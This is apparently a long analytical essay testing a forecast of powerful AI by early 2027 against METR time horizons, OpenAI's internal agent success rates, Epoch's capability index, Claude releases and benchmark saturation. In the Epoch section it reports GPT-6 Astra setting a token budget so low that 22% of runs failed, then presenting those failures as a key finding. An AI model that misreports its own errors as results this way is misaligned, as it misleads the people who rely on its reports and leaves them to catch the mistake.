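Even so, forecasters close to the data had not expected such fast growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast. By March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), though she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. GPT-6 Astra's score is about equal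 to her 80th percentile.

At 80% reliability, horizons are far shorter. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post by Greenblatt from earlier in 2026, put the best public models at a bit over an hour and the best unreleased ones at a bit under two. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours is around ten times the public figure, whereas GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The 50% horizon therefore seems to have grown faster than the 80% horizon. Greenblatt does not put much weight on the 80% figure because he thinks it increasingly depends on niche tasks with little bearing on software engineering or AI research.

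If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is between 5.5 and ten times its 80% horizon, its 80% horizon is between four and seven hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a much higher 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That figure was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score that combines many benchmarks, not measured directly. Naam quotes it to argue that such extrapolations run far ahead of companies' own data. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's result, because with a curve as steep as GPT-5's, 26.7 hours at 80% would mean almost 150 hours at 50%, nearly four times the reported working week.

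### How far the numbers could be off

Critics have long complained that there are too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could have raised its models' horizons by training them on such contests. The enlarged suites make this harder, but a model's horizon still depends on which tasks are included, and there are fewer tasks at the lengths the newest models reach.

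The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks in the January suite, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. METR normally treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some engineers fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

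Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. This could happen if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, whose faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. The data to check this are not public.

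There is also an error in the other direction, because METR's contractors start each task without the background an employee would have. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, so a 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer 40 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They instead fit the curve's shape to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces. The result is close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for an AI a half-hour task is barely harder than a two-minute one. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although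 both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicts results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

This could make growth look faster in a trend line that starts in 2023, because GPT-4's horizon that year was about 3 minutes, within the flat stretch where doublings came easily. Later models are above that stretch, and their horizons have still grown quickly. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, horizons went from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. That is only two models from one company, but it agrees well with the 3.6 months in the November update. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

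Their finding is more worrying when the trend is extended to longer tasks. If difficulty can level off for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, it might also level off, or rise steeply, for tasks that take between a week and several months. The data they analysed included almost no tasks that long, and the early-2027 date depends on how difficulty changes over that range.

### Comparing the trend with the milestones

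Under Greenblatt's rule of halving METR's figure, Mythos Preview's 16 hours is just enough to meet the March 2026 milestone. Anthropic's researchers were already using the model that month, so AI met the milestone on time, about nine months earlier than Greenblatt expected. If METR's figure should be divided by three instead, AI may have fallen short of the milestone.

The next step was much bigger. The June milestone, two weeks of work, needs a METR horizon of about 160 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is two doublings short of that, or about seven months at the current pace. Since METR's November update covered public models, GPT-6 Astra was out by 20 November at the latest, and counting from that day gives the latest date on each assumption:

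| Assumption | Doublings still needed | Months needed | June 2026 milestone met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 2 | 7.2 | Late June 2027 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 2 | 8.6 | August 2027 |
| Doubling every 2.9 months | 2 | 5.8 | Mid-May 2027 |
| Internal tasks a third as long as METR's, not half | 2.6 | 9.3 | Late August 2027 |
| True horizon 2.3 times higher (92 hours) | 0.8 | 2.9 | Mid-February 2027 |
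| True horizon 2.3 times lower (17 hours) | 3.2 | 11.5 | Early November 2027 |

The last four rows use a 3.6-month doubling time unless the row gives another. The bottom two rows probably overstate the uncertainty, because Greenblatt derived his factor of one half from METR's published horizons. If those horizons are all too high or too low by the same amount, his factor already corrects for part of the error.

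On nearly every row, then, AI meets the June 2026 milestone eight months to a year or more late. An unreleased model could meet it sooner, and that would count, because the forecast only requires powerful AI to exist. But the lead Greenblatt described is less than one doubling: unreleased models could finish tasks of a bit under two hours, and released ones a bit over one. That lead would bring the date forward by about three months, to the spring of 2027.

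GPT-6 Astra's horizon corresponds to about 20 hours of internal work, which the timeline has AI reaching in April 2026. By this measure, AI was up to seven months behind on 20 November. If it progressed at the timeline's pace from then on, powerful AI would arrive by about October 2027, narrowly missing early 2027. But to keep that pace, horizons would have to double more than once a month, about four times faster than they do now.

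The milestones require success only more than half the time. Anyone handing over two-week jobs without checking each result would want a higher success rate. Reaching the same 160 hours at 80% reliability would take more than four doublings, or 16 to 19 months.

The gap widens after June. In the September 2026 milestone, AI usually completes tasks that would take an engineer many months. If "many months" means six, or about 1,000 working hours, a model would need a METR horizon of 2,000 hours, which is 50 times GPT-6 Astra's. On the current trend, models would reach that horizon in 20 months.

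Only faster-than-exponential growth could close that gap by July. Such growth is a serious possibility, because the doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 get shorter in turn, as they would if each doubling were easier than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, AI meets the June 2026 milestone only about ten days sooner than in the first row of the table, and the September one after 16 months instead of 20. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, AI meets the September milestone after 13 months, which is still the end of 2027. AI would meet it by 1 July 2027 only if each doubling took about half as long as the one before, starting now.

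The record so far doesn't support anything that steep. METR found that an exponential fitted the trend for models released up to March 2025 better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *AI 2027* also included a faster-than-exponential line. β-redex, a commenter in tdo's thread, read that line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025; GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Judging by Greenblatt's post, the best public models were still at a bit over an hour some way into 2026.

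## Do those results carry over to real research and office work?

The results carry over only in part. Inside OpenAI in October 2026, AI agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra implies a success rate of nearly 90% on tasks of that length, assuming its success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's. Some of this gap exists because the two organisations measure different things, but some of it is real, and models do worst on work that calls for judgement.

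### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how its staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. OpenAI looked at jobs that researchers had given the agents during their ordinary work, and estimated how long each job would have taken a person and how often the agent finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the March figure for two-to-four-hour tasks as 23%. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same months.

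OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, used an AI agent to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out every case where the outcome was uncertain. That probably favours tasks with a clear result, which are also the ones agents are best at. The report counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so figures from the two reports don't form one series.

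Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These rates mix short and long tasks, so length may account for part of the difference. Still, the 25% rate fits poorly with the early-2027 date, because in Greenblatt's milestones for both March and June 2026, AI usually succeeds at hard jobs of this kind.

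METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into time horizons. Two success rates are enough to determine the curve if we treat every task in a band as having the same length, the band's geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 for the other).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
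| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon in the last row is much less reliable than the 50% horizon, because both bands are far longer than 15 minutes. Rounding in the October percentages alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes.

Taken at face value, 2 hours 13 minutes is a poor result for the milestone timeline. Greenblatt's starting point for October 2025 was 1.5 hours, and the timeline has AI passing 2 hours 13 minutes only five or six weeks later. The March 2026 milestone is a full day. OpenAI's figure is also well short of Greenblatt's own expectation of nearly a day by December 2026, which METR's measurements had comfortably exceeded. Between March and October the horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate it would reach one day in the summer of 2027 and two weeks,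 the June 2026 milestone, around the end of 2028.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the same data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compares horizons at 80% success, using the November report for OpenAI and the Gemini 4 model card (the technical summary published with the model) for Google. For the benchmarks, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons.

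| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR-style estimate for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Naam works backwards from the bottom row and puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at 12 minutes and Google's at 9. METR's formula gives 16 minutes for OpenAI, which is close to Naam's estimate and supports his reading of OpenAI's data.

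The bottom row is the weakest comparison because it compares the frontier of all models with the models that staff at two companies were using. It also depends on the 26.7 hours, which is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements. The top row has neither problem. If it is based on the same internal horizons, Naam's benchmark figure for these models is six to seven hours, which falls within the 80% horizon of four to seven hours that METR's result for GPT-6 Astra implies. Rejecting the 26.7 hours therefore doesn't explain the 33 in the top row.

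Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. He leaves Anthropic out because it has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the bottom row, but not the top row, which has the same models on both sides of the comparison.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what this gap means.

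### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the jobs that researchers give agents are probably impossible, for instance because the idea behind them was wrong, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Naam also raises this objection. If one job in five is impossible, METR's formula gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest. Agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs, so the impossible share of those tasks can't be much higher than a fifth.

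Familiarity with the work matters more. The human times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* come from capable newcomers, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and what colleagues have recently tried. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a researcher, its four-hour task might take METR's contractors several days.

If a newcomer needs five times as long as an employee, and we also account for the impossible jobs, OpenAI's 50% horizon would rise to about 20 hours on METR's scale, which is what Greenblatt's rule of halving predicts from GPT-6 Astra's score. Naam's figure of 33 would shrink to 2 or 3. The one-fifth figure and the factor of five are both invented, so this does not show that the gap is an illusion. But fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to make the two sets of data agree, so Naam's conclusion that the charts are wrong is too strong.

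The right scale depends on the question. Greenblatt's milestones use a newcomer's time, and by that measure OpenAI's agents may be well past the March milestone, though they would be only a quarter of the way to June's 80 hours. But an employee's time is better for estimating how much research AI could take over at OpenAI, because the agents would be replacing employees.

Missing context also makes the agents themselves perform worse. A researcher's request may leave out much of what a colleague would already know. A company could fix some of that by keeping better records and letting agents read them, which could improve results quickly without a smarter model.

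OpenAI's 46% and 35% count only work that agents finished without human intervention. In the September report, OpenAI wrote that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% unaided rate means that agents succeeded more than 70% of the time when successes with human help are included. Success with help is how OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such agents are clearly useful, since the median researcher in a survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. But powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks, so the unaided rate is the relevant one here.

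Errors by the AI classifier that judges outcomes could also distort the results, especially at the 80% success level. If the classifier got one outcome in ten wrong at random, even a perfect agent would score 90%, and an agent would need a true success rate of 87.5% to score 80%.

All of these points make the agents look better than Naam's ratios do. But the 46% success rate is probably higher than it would be across all of researchers' work, because they give agents the tasks they think agents can manage and keep the rest. High-level planning, for example, was still a minimal share of what agents produced at OpenAI in August.

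Naam also says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The implied 80% horizons support him, though they are weak evidence, rising only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. His case is weaker at 50%, where OpenAI's horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with about 3.8-fold on METR's trend. So agents improved fast on real work, but more slowly than on METR's tasks. Even this is uncertain, because researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. They may equally have moved on to harder jobs, in which case the true improvement was larger.

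### Work that calls for judgement

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the output against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. That 17-point gap is good evidence that benchmarks don't measure some part of office work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas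 and stick with their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

An average score of 82% doesn't mean that models can do 82% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, notes that models may be earning their points on the easier rubric items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If an employee made this mistake, the harm would be greater than the loss of a few rubric points suggests, because someone else would have to catch it.

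"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round it dropped a basic chart-making task, since Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The standard is also demanding, since human employees presumably have their first drafts sent back sometimes.

METR's November update included judgement tasks that bear more directly on AI R&D. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. METR's staff design evaluations as part of their daily work, so they are well placed to judge, but they may also have firm tastes about what makes a good one. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

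OpenAI's researchers have mixed views of its agents. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

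### Consistency and computer use

An agent that works alone for a week must also avoid silly mistakes, because small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time. Agents can often find and fix their mistakes, which is why their horizons are as long as they are, but GPT-6 Astra did not fix the token budget.

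Powerful AI must also be better at using a computer than the most capable people. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for this skill, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Cutting the time almost in half is a large improvement for one step between models, but Astra still fell more than a quarter short of a full score. It is also unclear whether 40 minutes is fast enough. The definition of powerful AI requires 10 to 100 times human speed, and Astra would reach 10 times only if the tasks took a person nearly seven hours.

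### Why training could produce this pattern

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, something grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the better grades more likely. If the task is to write code that passes tests or to prove a theorem, a computer can grade the attempts at almost no cost, so the model can practise on an enormous scale. Companies can't easily do this when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is with choosing a new research direction. It might take a year to find out whether a direction was a good one, and the result would be a single grade that depended a lot on luck.

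Companies can replace the automatic grader with a person or another AI, but people are slow and expensive. An AI grader passes on its own errors in judgment, and if models rate their own output above better human work, as Epoch found, training on their grades would make that bias worse. It is therefore reasonable for Amodei to be confident about tasks that can be checked and uncertain about those that can't.

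This account fits most of the evidence. In Epoch's October round, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. METR's evaluation-design task also fits, because a model gets no feedback on the quality of its design until an expert reads it.

OpenAI's results for different kinds of work fit less well with the idea that agents do better when work is easy to check. Serving code can be checked by running and timing it, but agents completed only 25% of those tasks. They completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, where it takes some judgement to decide whether a wobble in a graph matters. Perhaps the serving tasks were longer, or depended on private code unlike anything the models had been trained on. Whatever the reason, agents also fail at plenty of work that a computer could grade, and some of those failures should be easier to fix than a lack of judgement.

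AI is getting better at real work. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and a month later Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If Epoch kept its tasks and grading the same, that is a big jump for a minor version of Claude, though GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra. The last few points may also be the hardest to gain, since they include noticing one's own mistakes.

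Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year ago. That is real progress, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Two verbal grades are also not enough to project progress to July 2027. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

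## How much better did each new Claude model get?

Anthropic's models improved fairly steadily between early 2025 and November 2026, apart from one jump. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, gained about as much in two months as earlier models had in six. Later models improved further, but without another jump of that size.

### The releases

| Model | Released | Who could use it | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ECI |
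|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anyone | 62.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anyone | 72.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anyone | 80.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Anyone | 80.8% | – | About 153 (AECI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations | 93.9% | – | About 161 (AECI) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anyone (Fable), selected organisations (Mythos) | – | 44.5% | 161 |
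| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Anyone (Fable), selected organisations (Mythos) | – | 55.8% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By 23 October 2026 | Anyone | – | – | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Anyone (Fable), approved applicants (Mythos) | – | – | Roughly tied for first |

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are coding benchmarks. The SWE-bench scores are Anthropic's own, and OpenAI published the Terminal-Bench scores with GPT-6 Astra. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the other ECI scores are Epoch AI's. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 during 2026.

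Fable and Mythos are two names for the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both.

The safeguards can make Fable's published scores understate what the underlying model can do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead, mostly science questions.

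Release dates also lag behind the technology. The public got a Mythos-class model two months after Anthropic's partners did. METR (2026) had drawn its conclusions about a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch.

### How the ECI works

Companies keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones, so comparing raw scores over time is misleading. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a later version with different tests, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

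Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by putting many benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve METR uses for time horizons. Epoch estimates every C, D and a together from a table of models' benchmark scores. The table can be missing scores for some models on some benchmarks. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the shared medium benchmark lets Epoch place all three on the same difficulty scale.

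The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The two releases were a little under 14 months apart, so one point represents about three weeks of progress.

How much a gain in points raises a model's benchmark score depends on where the score starts. On a benchmark with a = 0.1, an 8-point gain would take a model from 50% to 69%, but a model already at 90% only to 95%. Benchmarks near their ceiling are therefore a poor measure of how much better a new model is.

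Epoch's scores can also change after publication. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, their scores were 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). New test results can change the estimates, and so can new methods, such as the Bayesian model that Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to get better uncertainty estimates. Comparisons are safest between scores published on the same day.

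AECI uses Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not interchangeable with Epoch's. Anthropic changed the index's name in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview the day after publication to avoid confusion between the two indexes.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Until April 2026, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose in nearly a straight line, at about 15.7 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That 8-point gain took two months, but would have taken six at the old rate.

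The size of the speedup depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated that if it begins at Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times the old rate. If it begins one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rose only to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. Moving the start by one model changes the estimate this much because there are so few data points after the break.

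SWE-bench Verified shows the same thing. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 1.7 tasks for every one it failed. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 solved 4.2 for every failure, and Mythos Preview has since solved about 15. The ratio rose more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than it had in those nine months. But Opus 4.6 had scored no better than Opus 4.5, so some of the jump may have been overdue.

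The jump also looks smaller beside other companies' models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that when outsiders converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch's scale, it was close to the industry's trend. One explanation for the difference is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, where Mythos Preview was strongest. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the converted score came from the same Anthropic data. In that case, the jump looks smaller mainly because Mythos Preview is being compared with the whole industry instead of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, was partly catching up.

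The cause of the jump matters more than its size for the early-2027 date. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research several-fold, each model would help build the next one sooner, and more jumps should follow. If Anthropic had simply trained a much bigger model, it would have gained some progress early but could not keep doing so at the same rate. The model's price, about five times that of its predecessors, suggests it was much bigger. Anthropic also interviewed the people involved and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It did not publish the details, though outside reviewers saw more.

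*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also considers what would happen if the pace continued. It converts the jump into a time-horizon doubling time of about one month and puts that into AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which then predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by about February 2027, the same month that Greenblatt's milestone timeline has AI automating AI R&D. The post treats this as unlikely and Mythos Preview as a probable outlier. Mythos Preview still gave better evidence for Anthropic's date than any other single release.

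### What came after

Opus 4.7 came out nine days later, and its AECI score was back on the old trend. This is only weak evidence that the jump was a one-off, because Opus is a smaller class of model and there was little time to use Mythos Preview to help build it.

Mythos 5 is a better test. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not find the limit of the model's abilities, but considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Two months after the jump, Anthropic told customers to expect a model comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price, so most of the improvement was in price.

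The evidence on the autumn models is more favourable, though much of it comes from Anthropic. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR then judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based largely on a contest in training a small language model quickly. It still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D.

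Fable 5.2's gains over Opus 5.5 were uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found minimal improvement on some benchmarks and a large one on the Remote Labor Index, which he took as proof that Fable 5.2 could do some previously impossible tasks. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge rates finished office work. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better for most everyday purposes.

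Epoch's scores suggest that Claude models improved by roughly 21 points a year. Fable 5 scored 161 in June, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, and Opus 5.5 scored 169 by 23 October. Part of the rise may come from Epoch's revisions, since Fable 5.1's score rose 2 points although the model hadn't changed. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 16 points a year, about the same as Anthropic's earlier rate on AECI. Both rates are a little low because Opus 5.5 was released before 23 October.

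Progress looks faster on AECI, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025. After replotting METR's graph, dprkay (2026) argued in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well, but that a jump with no later speed-up does not. But on both indexes, progress since April has been far slower than the 67 points a year that made the jump so striking.

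### Hacking

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so that selected organisations could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the company's claims against the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them.

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of the ECI. Most of them test exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, but several of the tests they relied on used an early version of Mythos Preview or gave scores close to the maximum.

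The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a code library that other AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

The advance in exploitation lasted. On the old trend, the best models would not have caught up with Mythos Preview until around November. By 23 October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. But a computer can check whether an exploit works, so this advance is little evidence about skills that a computer can't grade.

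### Which coding benchmarks are saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Earlier score | Later score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve real issues in popular Python projects | 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 93.9% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Yes |
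| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes to more complex projects | About 23% (best models, September 2025) | 80.3% (Fable 5, June 2026) | Getting close |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 44.5% (Fable 5, June 2026) | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | No |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Write code that meets a real project's quality standards | 53.5% (Fable 5, June 2026) | 53.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | No |

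The dates in the last two columns are the models' release dates. Opus 4 scored about 43% on the first version of Terminal-Bench in May 2025, but the tasks have changed since. Epoch's MirrorCode is another unusually demanding test, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code.

It is easy to mistake a pause for a ceiling. In March 2026, the leaderboard on AgentWiki had Opus 4.5 at 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, with models from MiniMax, OpenAI and Google between 78% and 80.2%. Bunching like that often means that the remaining tasks are faulty. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two weeks later, so most of the remaining tasks were solvable after all. (The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may also have seen some of the answers in training.)

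Scores on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, are now similarly bunched, so it no longer separates weak coding models from strong ones. In OpenAI's results, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1%, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 they score 19.1% and 57.9%.

In November 2025, Greenblatt was too cautious about how quickly models would saturate the benchmarks that existed then. He thought benchmarks of this sort would take another year or more, but SWE-bench Verified took less than five months. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from about 23% to 80% in nine months, although some of that gain may reflect better test setups. Newer benchmarks are still far from saturated, but that doesn't support his prediction, because people design new benchmarks to be hard for the latest models.

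### Why a saturated benchmark is not an automated engineer

Greenblatt was wrong about the benchmarks but could still be right about the date, because SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small jobs. The programmers OpenAI hired to vet it in 2024 judged that about nine in ten of the tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, whereas the June 2026 milestone is two weeks of work.

The tests also check only whether the code works. A team maintaining the code for years also cares whether it is clear and fits in with the rest of the project. FrontierCode scores these things as well, and the best models in OpenAI's results get about 53%, with no improvement between June and September.

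Benchmark tasks also come with set goals, while engineers spend much of their time working out what the goal should be. METR saw Mythos 5 struggle with this. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in hard tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate R&D projects lasting several weeks.

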